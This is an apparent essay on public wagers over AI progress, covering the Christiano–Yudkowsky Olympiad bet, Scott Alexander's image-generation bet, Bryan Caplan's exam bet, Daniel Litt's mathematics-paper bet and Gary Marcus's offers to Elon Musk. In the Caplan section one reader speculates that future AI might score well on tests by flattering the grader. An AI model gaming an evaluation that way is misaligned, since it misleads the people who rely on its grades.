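Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability. Each model had one submission and wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in ordinary mathematical prose that no software can check. That was probably harder than it sounds, because an easy exam raises the score needed for gold. Christiano had worried about years when four solved problems would be enough, but in 2025 the models needed five.

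The criticism is persuasive about July 2025, but it doesn't justify Christiano's 2021 forecast. If AI could already solve such problems by May 2025, the progress he had thought unlikely happened before the contest. Someone who had followed the field closely had less to learn from the medal than someone whose estimate was still 8%.

One LessWrong writer who doubts that language models will ever be truly creative said the result was obvious in advance and no reason to update. He had bet on it at around 20% and made 106 mana. He thought the problems needed only routine techniques, so in his view AI could win gold and still hit a wall later. Another user replied that AI winning gold when it did, rather than six months later, was still some evidence against such a wall.

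### Whether either man changed his mind

Christiano had begun explaining his error before the contest. He thought his first estimates were a classic case of overrating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, since he had competed at the Olympiad in 2008. He also noted that Yudkowsky had picked the question on which they disagreed most, so it was likely to be one of Christiano's weak spots. He wrote that the bias and a wish to stay consistent had kept his final number too low. But he didn't think they were the main cause, because public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

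This is a better response to losing than most bettors manage, but it is mainly about mathematics. Both men can find support for their views on takeoff in what happened. In 2021, Yudkowsky asked what part of Christiano's view ruled out a shocking headline about theorem proving followed by another a year later. The silver medal of 2024 and the gold of 2025 fit that description well. But the winners were two of the best-funded AI developers in the world, working on a problem that many groups had taken up, and Christiano expects progress to come from such conditions. He had also guessed that if an AI won gold, there was only a 20% chance it would solve all six problems. He suspected that Yudkowsky would give a higher figure and suggested a side bet, but they never agreed on one.

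One reader who returned to Christiano's post after the announcement had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement. Christiano had promised that if he lost, he would move to about 40% on transformative AI by 2040 and 50% on a hard takeoff. He confirmed the loss, but he doesn't seem to have published new figures for either forecast. Yudkowsky had no comparable update to make, since he had won with a forecast of 16% and had never claimed that gold was likely.

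## Scott Alexander's image-generation bet, claimed in 2022 and again in 2025

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would be able to follow complicated instructions within three years. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which turned written prompts into pictures. It was bad at compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the way a sentence specifies. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside them, he got the right shapes and colors in the wrong arrangement.

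On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that he expected such problems to go away "with a few months of future research." Vitor thought these problems showed that the systems had no internal model of the world. Truly solving them seemed to Vitor "AI-complete," meaning about as hard as building AGI.

Alexander reprinted the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, he would pick the best image model that either of them could get access to, and they would generate ten images for each of five prompts:

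- Stained glass picture: a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth.
- Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat.
- Digital art picture: a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert.
- 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick.
- Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

A prompt passed if at least one of its ten images was "correct in every particular," and Alexander needed three of the five prompts to pass to win. He would announce the result on his blog. If the two bettors disagreed, the judge would be Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who had written in favor of scaling up AI models.

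The standard for each image was strict, but allowing ten attempts per prompt made the bet much easier to win. A model that gets each scene right only one time in ten has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct image per prompt (1 − 0.9¹⁰). It then has a 77% chance of passing three or more prompts, enough for Alexander to win the bet. Soon after agreeing to the bet, Vitor realized that the rule was too generous to Alexander, but didn't try to back out.

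### What Alexander and Marcus disagreed about

In *My Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained why he was confident. He had noticed a cycle in which a company released an impressive AI, and somebody, usually the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, found simple tasks that it failed. Marcus would say the tasks required real understanding, and a bigger model would then do them. Alexander took nine prompts that Marcus had shown GPT-2 failing and tried them on an advanced version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he graded.

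He expected the same with pictures, and predicted that in a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was a lot bigger "but otherwise basically no different," and that it would solve all these problems. He also stressed that he hadn't proved Marcus wrong, because a better chatbot can fix every known mistake of an older one and still have nothing like human intelligence.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right. But he had meant his examples as symptoms. He cared whether the same kinds of failure kept turning up, and he thought they would, because the systems still had no reliable model of the world. Developers might also have added his published examples to their training data, which they kept secret. Alexander had tried to rule this out by testing similar questions with different details.

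Marcus's frequent co-author, Ernest Davis, pointed out that Alexander had retested only questions that the old model got wrong, so he couldn't see whether the new one had started failing others. A model that answered correctly at random half the time would appear to fix half its past mistakes without improving at all. Davis ran every question from an article he and Marcus had written about GPT-3, and found a much smaller improvement and some new failures. This kind of selection can't explain all the later progress, however. A reader later tested GPT-4 on 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed, and it solved them all, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*.

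Marcus offered Alexander a different bet, that he and Davis could find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting unrestricted access. Alexander wouldn't bet on GPT-4 being perfect, "as if anything ever is," as quoted in Scene Wiki's *GPT-4*, part of an unofficial archive of the blog. Instead, he gave a 97% chance that by 2030 a language model would be significantly better by Marcus's own admission. Neither proposal tested their disagreement, because Marcus was predicting that some failures would remain and Alexander that there would be fewer, and they could easily both have been right. The bet with Vitor was a better test, because Vitor expected that image models would not be able to produce even these five scenes within three years.

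### Victory after three months

In September 2022, Alexander announced the result in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. A reader who worked at Google had run the prompts, with permission, on two unreleased models, Imagen and PARTI. Alexander gave Imagen three passes out of five and PARTI two. PARTI got a third scene right on its eleventh image, but the limit was ten. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion scored zero.

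Google's safety rules kept Imagen from drawing people, so the prompts used robots instead. Alexander judged that Imagen passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts, though he had to count a robot in a little hat as a farmer. He considered its success some evidence that scale and ordinary progress could be enough, but didn't claim that Imagen had "fully mastered compositionality." He pointed out that Google had announced Imagen in May, so an AI had probably reached this level before he made the bet.

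Alexander had graded the images himself, and many of his readers thought he had been too lenient. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labeling company Surge AI, then asked ten of its professional raters to judge them. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the llama, because some thought the bell was a globe or weren't sure it was attached to the animal. None of the raters thought any robot looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange.

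Chen also asked 20 raters to compare Imagen's pictures with DALL-E 2's, without telling them which was which. They preferred DALL-E 2 for the fox and the farmer, and Imagen for the other three prompts. Their preferences suggest a much smaller improvement than Alexander's scores, which were three for Imagen and zero for DALL-E 2.

In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) attacked Alexander's experiment for using only five prompts, allowing ten attempts at each, trying several models and celebrating the best result. Marcus preferred Winoground, a benchmark of 1,600 items on which people scored about 90% and none of the tested models did much better than chance. It includes pairs of captions such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants." His statistical criticism was sound, but Winoground tests whether a model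 can match captions to pictures, so it wouldn't have shown whether Imagen could draw Alexander's scenes.

Marcus also accused Google of granting exclusive access to a friendly journalist. Alexander replied that he had begged people to run his prompts, and that any fault was his. He accepted some of what Marcus said about how confident to be after five examples, but still thought the pictures were "some evidence." Vitor objected to the article's remark that he had no apparent scientific credentials. He replied that the bet was never meant to settle the question scientifically. He said it was meant to state intuitions in a way that events could prove wrong, and to make it harder to change the criteria afterwards.

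According to Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen*, Alexander withdrew his claim after seeing Chen's survey, apologized to Vitor and said he was adding the error to his list of mistakes. He keeps that list, Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes*, to help readers assess his credibility. It covers cases where someone convinced him he had been fundamentally wrong about a major part of a post, and it leaves out failed predictions.

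Alexander corrected himself quickly and completely because his readers argued with him. But he had claimed victory in the headline of a full post, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) also released as an episode, and he withdrew the claim in a short numbered item among other news. People who had seen only the headline could easily have missed the retraction.

### Angry traders and a missing bell

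Forecasters expected the delay to be short. In *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), Metaculus asked whether a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. Its 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%. Alexander reported that prediction market users put it at 62%.

In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen (2024) reported that five raters had passed DALL-E 3 on only the cat and farmer prompts. Nine of its ten cat pictures were correct, but only two of the farmer pictures were. None of the llamas had a bell on its tail, and none of the ravens had a key. All 50 images from Midjourney, a rival generator, failed.

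The fox prompt came closest to giving Alexander his third pass. Chen asked people who write image descriptions for Surge AI to describe two near misses without seeing the prompt. This was a fair test, because people who know what a picture is supposed to show tend to see it. They described one fox as wearing lipstick but floating in front of the astronaut. In the other picture, the astronaut was holding the fox, but they saw a cherry or a tongue instead of lipstick.

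Some traders were furious, and one called Chen an asshole. They had little reason to suspect him of bias against AI, because he had called himself an AI optimist and still expected Alexander to win by 2025. He also doubted that the bet measured understanding very well, because its prompts weren't especially detailed.

Alexander had named DALL-E 3 in his 2022 prediction. The model came out roughly when he expected but failed three of the five prompts.

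Around the end of 2024, a LessWrong user tested Google's Imagen 3 in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* and scored it four out of five, failing it only on the raven. Alexander later gave it three, because he couldn't see any lipstick on the fox. Either score would have won the bet. Alexander tried to reach Chen for a ruling, got no answer, and decided to wait for the deadline.

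### The second claim

On 1 June 2025, a reader ran the prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alexander counted five passes out of five, all on the first try, and announced in July that he had won. Gwern agreed that he had "clearly won the bet" and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. One reader insisted in the Astral Codex Ten comments that the ball was obviously orange, but Alexander would have won without that pass.

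The 2025 result was much better evidence than the 2022 one. A model with a one-in-ten chance on each image would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting all five scenes right on the first try. Alexander conceded that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had gotten some scenes right by coincidence. If Chen had been more lenient in 2022, Alexander would have won the bet with a model that probably couldn't do the task reliably.

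Alexander then used the win to argue more broadly that pattern-matching and understanding differ only in how deep the patterns go. GPT-4o still failed a harder prompt he gave it, which asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. He compared this failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but admitted that he couldn't prove the comparison was right.

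In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus congratulated Alexander on winning but objected to his opening line, which said the bet was about whether AI would "master" compositionality. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He also noted that the bet's five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them.

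The training objection is reasonable but probably doesn't explain the result. One commenter tried altered versions of two examples Marcus had complained about in 2022, and GPT-4o, or whatever model the free version of ChatGPT was using, correctly drew a stack of colored blocks and a horse riding a cowboy. Another comment, apparently by Alexander, said the models did about as well on other prompts of similar difficulty, but gave no figures. Marcus found GPT-4o much better than DALL-E 2.

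Vitor was therefore wrong that drawing these scenes would require something close to human-level AI. Vitor may still have been right that it requires an internal model of the world, since GPT-4o could have acquired one in training, and the pictures alone can't show whether it did. Alexander didn't show that scale was enough, either. The terms allowed any kind of model, and one commenter thought the main advance was that GPT-4o handled text and images in a single system, whereas earlier generators had joined two separate ones. The bet didn't cover Marcus's claim that new failures would remain easy to find, and his own tests supported that claim.

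Most of the argument in the comments was about whom Alexander had beaten. Marcus complained that Alexander had gone after "a rando" and made it sound as though he had answered Marcus. A reader replied that Alexander had made a bet with Vitor, won it and reported it, and owed Marcus nothing. That is true of the bet, but the post also named Marcus and presented the result as progress in "the same debate."

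Alexander's post included no concession from Vitor and ended by asking Vitor to email him about the $100. Marcus proposed a new bet, predicting that clear failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander remained convinced that he had been right about scaling, and wrote in a 2026 open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker that what he had told Marcus in 2022 "did a pretty good job of predicting what happened."

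## Two professors who judged their own bets: Caplan's exams and Litt's mathematics papers

Alexander graded the pictures in his own bet and at first declared victory far too early. The economist Bryan Caplan and the mathematician Daniel Litt also judged their own bets, but both were skeptics, so they would lose money by judging an AI's work generously. Both changed their minds years before their deadlines. Litt conceded, while Caplan said only that he expected to lose and kept the bet open.

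### A D in labor economics

In late 2022, Caplan's George Mason University colleague Tyler Cowen kept emailing him to praise ChatGPT, and another colleague, Alex Tabarrok, assured him that AIs could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan tested the claim by giving ChatGPT his fall 2022 midterm in labor economics. It scored 31 out of 100, a D, as Barnett recounts in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Caplan said this was even worse than he'd expected and reinforced his suspicion that enthusiasts pick out the best output.

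The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that this was like finding a chess-playing horse unimpressive because it won only three games in ten. Barnett agreed. He pointed out that ten years earlier computers usually couldn't answer an economics question coherently, so a D showed very fast progress. He challenged Caplan to bet on what would happen next.

Caplan's reasons for accepting had little to do with how language models work. In Caplan's *AI Bet!*, he put the share of new technologies that grossly overpromise and underdeliver at 95% or more, and he compared enthusiasm for AI to mass hysteria. The terms were:

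- By 30 January 2029, Caplan gives his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each.
- Caplan grades the answers as if one of his students had written them.
- Caplan owes Barnett $500 if the AI gets an A on at least five of the six, with an A- counting as an A. Otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500.
- Barnett pays his $500 in January 2023, under terms that already compensate him for expected inflation.
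- If Barnett suspects a flawed exam or unfair grading, he can appeal to Tabarrok, or to another economist both men accept, who can replace the exam with the one before it. If more than four exams drop out this way, the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back.
- If death or incapacity stops either man from complying, Caplan's heirs keep the $500.

The terms don't explicitly provide for the return of Barnett's own stake if he won, but he could not make a profit without it. They also made Caplan the judge, with appeals going to the colleague whose boast had started the argument.

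One reader replied that anybody who always applies a 95% base rate will be right 95% of the time and will miss every transformative technology until it is obvious. The same reader hesitated to take Barnett's side, because passing exams has little economic value and developers might not bother to train for it. Another doubted that exam results meant anything, because employers can learn little from school performance about how an AI would do on the job. Both readers had noticed that Caplan was betting on midterms although his claim was about technologies failing to deliver.

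### GPT-4 takes the exam, and then a new one

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a reader named Collin Gray ran the same midterm on it for Caplan. Caplan gave it 73 out of 100 in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. Only three students had scored higher than 73, and the cutoff for an A was 60.

Barnett had also tried the exam on GPT-4 and graded the answers himself, imitating Caplan's strictness. He gave it 66, a lower score than Caplan's, even though Barnett stood to gain from high marks and Caplan stood to lose. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 wrote different answers each time. Asked whether failures in the credit market would make a selfish person more eager to stay in school, it answered "false" for Caplan and scored 4 out of 10, and "true" for Barnett and scored 10. But the two long questions suggest that Barnett was the harsher grader, since he awarded 17 of the 40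 points and Caplan awarded 32 for broadly similar answers.

Caplan first thought that GPT-4 had been trained on his blog post about ChatGPT, which included the exam. Friends assured him that it hadn't, but to be sure, he gave GPT-4 an exam from a course he had never taught before. On 3 April, Caplan (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 had earned 74 of 90 points, the highest score in the class. This exam could not have been in GPT-4's training data, although the readings, including an essay by Caplan, might well have been.

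Readers were more surprised by the grading than by the score. One question asked whether an effective altruist should fund a universal basic income, or an experiment on one. According to Caplan's model answer, the income would be a waste, and the best reason for an experiment was to convince people that a basic income was folly. GPT-4 gave a more balanced answer and lost five of the 15 points. A reader called this "blatantly docking points for disagreeing with your politics." Another wondered whether the next generation of AI would do well on tests by working out how to flatter the grader, and a reader of Barnett's post suggested telling GPT-4 that Caplan would be grading it.

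An A from Caplan partly measures how well the test-taker can predict what Caplan thinks. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a model could improve its grade by learning more economics or by learning more about Caplan. It doesn't make the bet unfair, since the same is true of his students.

### Expecting to lose without conceding

After the first A, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If each of the six exams were a coin toss between an A and a B, an AI would get five or more A's about 11% of the time. On those assumptions, he had been almost 90% sure of winning a bet made at even odds. Three months later, he put his chance of winning at 10 to 15%.

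Caplan didn't concede, because he thought he might still win by luck. An AI with a 90% chance of an A on each of the six exams would get fewer than five As about 11% of the time, so his view was reasonable for a model that was good but uneven.

Caplan also remarked that high inflation was eroding the real value of what he would have to repay. A reader of his post pointed out that the terms had already adjusted for inflation. But they adjusted only for the inflation the two men expected, and a fixed sum still loses real value the longer Caplan waits to pay it. Meanwhile, he holds Barnett's $500, which would earn him about $133 in six years at 4% interest. His remark was probably a joke, but he has a small financial reason to let the bet continue.

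Caplan doesn't seem to have conceded or paid afterward. In both September 2024 and February 2025, traders on Manifold gave him a 7% chance of winning. On Metaculus, the median answer of 34 forecasters to *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020) was at one point January 2025, but that date apparently passed without an announcement. Caplan hasn't lost yet, so he isn't breaking the oath for bettors, reprinted by Metaculus, in which he promises to "admit defeat, pay promptly, and hold my tongue" when he loses.

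Still, Caplan has what Metaculus called a "(for now)" unbroken winning streak, and his record gives no sign that he expects it to end. The terms set a deadline of January 2029 and don't seem to prevent an earlier test. A current model could complete six midterms quickly, but neither man appears to have published a full set of grades.

In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), the interviewer told Caplan that he had bet against an AI getting A's on five of six exams, "and now one has." GPT-4 had taken only two of his exams. Caplan didn't correct the claim, but he answered more carefully, saying it was "a reasonable forecast" that he would lose and that he was hoping to get lucky.

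In the same interview, he said he now expected AI to affect the economy sooner and more strongly than he had thought. But he had originally expected very little effect, so even an impact ten times larger might not be huge. He pointed to the telephone, which he said dated from the 1870s and took about 80 years to provide reliable calls to Europe. He said he would still be amazed if GPT transformed the economy within a few years.

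The exam bet quickly corrected Caplan's view of what language models can do, but it barely changed his view that new technologies take decades to matter, which was most of his reason for betting. He repeats that view in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, where he compares AI to electricity and the internet. The outcome of the Karnofsky bet also depends on what Caplan finds plausible.

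### Litt's three-to-one odds

Litt is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto who works on algebraic geometry and number theory. On 9 March 2025 he started a thread on X making fun of grand predictions about AI. "When you want to smell a flower it'll smell for you," he wrote, as quoted in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. In the discussion that followed, he said AI models would probably be doing high-quality mathematical research within the next couple of decades. Besiroglu expected this sooner and proposed a bet.

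Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250. He would lose if, by 2030, AI could autonomously write number theory papers as good as those published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025. The *Annals* is one of the most selective mathematics journals and publishes around 40 papers a year. Litt presumably put his chance of losing below the 25% that those odds imply. He thought AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper, but the bet required AI to write it autonomously.

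Besiroglu (2025) opened a Manifold market on the outcome, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, and set out fuller terms there. The deadline was March 2030. The AI would get no detailed mathematical guidance and could use up to $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would decide the result, with no appeal.

Litt told traders on the page that the $100,000 was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper. He meant the bet as a proxy for whether the best models had an "absolute advantage over top mathematicians" in research, so the models would have to be able to produce such papers repeatedly. He allowed one exception, saying traders should expect a yes if an AI autonomously proved something like the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

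Litt also recognized that models might write great papers in some parts of number theory and be useless in others, and he wasn't sure how he would rule in that case. If the situation was unclear, he intended to lean toward giving Besiroglu the win. This was generous, but it means he may rule that AI has met the standard when a neutral judge would say that it hasn't.

Some traders thought this outcome very unlikely. One put the probability in single digits because the models then available kept making grievous mistakes on questions that were at all unusual. Another would have bet against it but worried about being cheated. With several hundred billion dollars on offer for apparent advances in AI, this trader could easily imagine a company claiming an autonomous result after giving the system a lot of human help. Litt could judge a paper's quality by reading it, but he would have had to take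 the company's word for how it was produced.

The price was 63% in October 2025 and 56% by December, according to two copies of Besiroglu's page. For anyone who believed the October figure, Besiroglu's side of the private bet had an expected profit of $380 on a $250 stake (0.63 × $750 − 0.37 × $250).

### Sixteen months of changing his mind

Litt was still cautious in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. In a reaction quoted by Willison (2025), he noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed obstacles such as long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data, but granted that AI might soon overcome some or all of them.

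In February 2026 Litt announced that he now expected to lose. He said his timelines had moved slowly over the year and that a difference of a few years didn't matter much to the long-term future of mathematics. But it bothered him that he had misjudged the models that already existed. He thought this had been "more apparent in the mood of my comments than their content," according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. Forecasters rarely admit this, and the admission is useful because readers of a social media thread pick up its mood and forget the caveats.

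Marginal Revolution called the statement very interesting and described Litt as someone generally seen as a skeptic who pushes back at hype. Litt's essay, *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, drew little attention on the forum Hacker News, where it had 13 points and two comments ten hours after someone posted it. One commenter agreed that progress had been impressive but complained about AI proofs that are extremely hard to check. The other seemed to recommend the Borges story that the title refers to.

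In April the Manifold price was back at 63%, its October level. By then the sole judge had said publicly that he expected to rule against himself, and he had earlier promised to resolve doubts in his opponent's favor. Traders may have thought "expect to lose" meant only slightly more likely than not, or many of them may not have heard about it.

The results that changed Litt's mind for good came over the next few months. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. Litt was one of nine mathematicians who signed a companion paper on the disproof. Another was Timothy Gowers, who said that if a human had submitted the disproof to the *Annals*, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation.

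In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim from 1939 that functions of a certain kind can always be run in reverse. He credited Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture belongs to algebraic geometry, one of Litt's fields. Mathematicians disagreed about what to infer from the counterexample. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes Andrew Blumberg as saying it hadn't changed his view of what AI can do, because searching an enormous number of polynomials for one that breaks a rule suits a machine.

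On 1 August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which reported that an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. For example, it had found new limits on how densely equal spheres can fill a space of many dimensions, and had settled a central open question by showing that a certain kind of infinite group exists. Litt conceded the following week, less than 18 months after making the bet and more than three and a half years before the deadline.

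### What the August results did and didn't meet

"It still has not happened, but I expect it will happen very soon," Litt told Be Giant. He was right that it hadn't. OpenAI's list of the fields its ten problems came from includes geometry, coding theory, group theory and quantum complexity, but not number theory. The model also hadn't written the papers autonomously, since it produced the mathematical arguments but people worked with it to turn them into manuscripts.

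Quality was also in dispute. Scientific American reported that experts who went through the nearly 250 pages in the days after the announcement grew frustrated with the scholarship, and the magazine judged the model far behind humans in academic rigor. Litt and Besiroglu had bet on papers, and a paper can fall short of the *Annals* standard even if it contains a new theorem worthy of the journal.

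Cost is the one condition that the results seem to meet easily. OpenAI estimated that the computing needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Scientific American took that as the total for all ten, while Willison (2026) took it as the cost of each. He also noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. This matters because someone in the Manifold thread, apparently Litt, interpreted the limit as applying to the average cost of getting a good paper, including failures. Even so, at $2,000 an attempt, a model could fail 49 times out of 50 and stay within the $100,000 limit.

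A result closer to the bet's terms appeared within a week of Litt's concession. On 10 August, Anthropic reported that it had told an unreleased Claude model to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on a single line. Mathematicians expect this to be true, and had proved it for at least 41.6% of those zeros. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the figure to 67.2%, in a paper that two of the company's mathematicians then checked. The result was in number theory, and Claude apparently had little guidance. It would have been a better example for Litt to cite when he conceded, though one paper still wouldn't have shown that a model could do such work repeatedly.

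### One paper and any paper

Litt gave Be Giant two explanations of his mistake. The simpler one was the speed of progress. In early 2025 the models seemed to know everything, and a person who knew that much would have been doing very good mathematics, so he concluded that the models lacked some other abilities. The models acquired those abilities much more easily than he had expected. Some turned out to be unnecessary, because a model that is superhuman in one respect can make up for weaknesses in others.

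Litt's second mistake was to expect AI to do mathematics in a more human way. He had imagined that a system able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. "That is definitely not true," he said in August. He described the models' best work as a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do, but said this might change within a year.

One trader in Besiroglu's market had relied on that assumption to argue that a yes would practically mean a technological singularity was under way. At $100,000 a paper, a company could match a year's output of the *Annals* for $4 million. For $400 million it could produce a hundred times as much, which the trader thought would be worth more than everything human mathematicians do in a year. It could then use the same ability for AI research. This reasoning works if the model can write any *Annals* paper. If it can write only certain kinds, the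 company may run out of suitable problems long before it has spent $400 million, and the model may not be good at AI research.

Litt therefore conceded the bet without accepting everything it was meant to show. He and Besiroglu had wanted to know whether models would beat top mathematicians at research in general. On 1 September, in Li and Litt's *Daniel Litt* (2026), an interview for the venture capital firm a16z, he called some of the recent results impressive but argued that solving problems is only one part of mathematics. He thought models still struggled with intuition, building theories and identifying the right questions. He had raised the same possibility long before he lost, when he asked in the Manifold thread what should happen if AI mastered some parts of mathematics and not others, which weakens any charge that he is moving the goalposts.

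He gradually revised his view over a year and then announced that he expected to lose. Six months later he suddenly conceded, and Be Giant's headline wrongly says that he "suddenly changed his mind."

### When the judge stands to lose

When the loser judges a bet, he can save his money by refusing to concede, but neither Caplan nor Litt did this. Caplan marked GPT-4 higher than his opponent had, then gave it a new exam that removed his last good excuse for not conceding. Litt ruled against himself even though the written terms would have let him wait. Because both could easily have held out, their statements are good evidence of what they believed.

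This honesty is less surprising than it looks, however. Barnett and Besiroglu probably wouldn't have accepted a judge they expected to cheat, and Barnett also secured a right to appeal. Each professor also stood to lose much more by seeming dishonest than by losing the bet. Caplan has built part of his public reputation on betting. Litt is known for assessing AI's mathematics carefully, and that reputation is worth far more to him than the $750 he could keep by refusing to recognize an obviously excellent paper.

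Both bets have a pot of $1,000, so we can estimate how much a bettor loses by conceding early. Someone with a 10% chance of winning gives up $100 on average. Caplan, who gave himself a 10 to 15% chance, didn't concede and so kept a chance worth $100 to $150. If Litt thought he had a 5% chance left when he conceded, doing so cost him about $50, and it brought him respectful interviews. His concession is a sign of good character, but it cost him so little that it doesn't reveal much about exactly how sure he was.

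Litt's concession also can't stand in for the event, because it was only a forecast, like Barnett's early concession in 2023. Litt made it just after deciding that his earlier forecasts were too slow. People who overcorrect after a mistake, or judges anxious to look fair, would concede too early. Anyone who cites the bet as proof that AI can write *Annals* papers on its own is citing Litt's expectation. In this respect Caplan's refusal, however convenient for his record, is more useful because it leaves open a test that somebody can still run, with six exams and a grade on each.

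Events since August have mostly favored Litt's forecast. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the one achievement Litt had said would be enough on its own.

Even that would not strictly have decided the bet. Litt's exception was for an autonomous proof, and Alpöge described guiding Claude to the right setting before it "far outpaced" him near the finish. Instead of a paper, Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs accepted it. His attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it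 an "unreadable travesty of slop," according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich said he did "not yet" understand the proof himself. Few referees would recommend such work to the *Annals*, but most judges in Litt's position would still have conceded the bet.

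The proof settled another of Litt's bets outright. In December 2024 he had bet Matt Schwartz, at even odds, that nobody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. He lost with about six weeks to go, and Schwartz won $200, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. This time Litt didn't have to judge anybody's work to settle the bet. His loss is still weak evidence that he had bet badly. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035, and Mowshowitz thought even odds were so favorable to Litt that he could easily have hedged. Mowshowitz also gave Litt credit for a joke, posted the day before the thread that led to Besiroglu's bet, about a person who believes that AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 but that Apple won't have a Siri powered by a language model until 2027.

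## Gary Marcus's wagers with Musk and Brundage

Caplan and Litt each had an opponent who was eager to bet. Gary Marcus, who had disputed Alexander's claims about his image-generation bet, has been challenging Elon Musk to bet on AI since 2022 and says Musk has never replied. Marcus did make a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, but under its terms each man pays the same amount whether he wins or loses.

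### Three offers to Elon Musk

In 2022, Musk told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against it, as Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) recount in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. He and Ernest Davis drew up five tests, and Musk would win if AI passed any three:

- Watch a film and explain what is going on, including what the characters want.
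- Read a novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
- Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, without gluing together existing libraries.
- Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that software can check.

Technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and other backers raised the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on his website. Musk didn't reply to Marcus's offer.

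In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year." Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this. Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh offered moments later to raise the sum to $10 million. Musk accepted neither offer. On 31 August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) reports in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that he offered Musk another $1 million bet and again heard nothing.

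### What an unanswered offer shows

Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed his forecast, and otherwise admit that it was only a hunch. But a sincere forecaster could have other reasons for ignoring the challenge. They called half a million dollars "chump change" for Musk, and accepting would have given a persistent critic years of publicity. Suppose Musk would ignore 98% of such challenges when he meant what he said, and all of them when he didn't. An onlooker who initially saw a 50% chance that he was sincere should lower it only to 49.5% when he doesn't respond.

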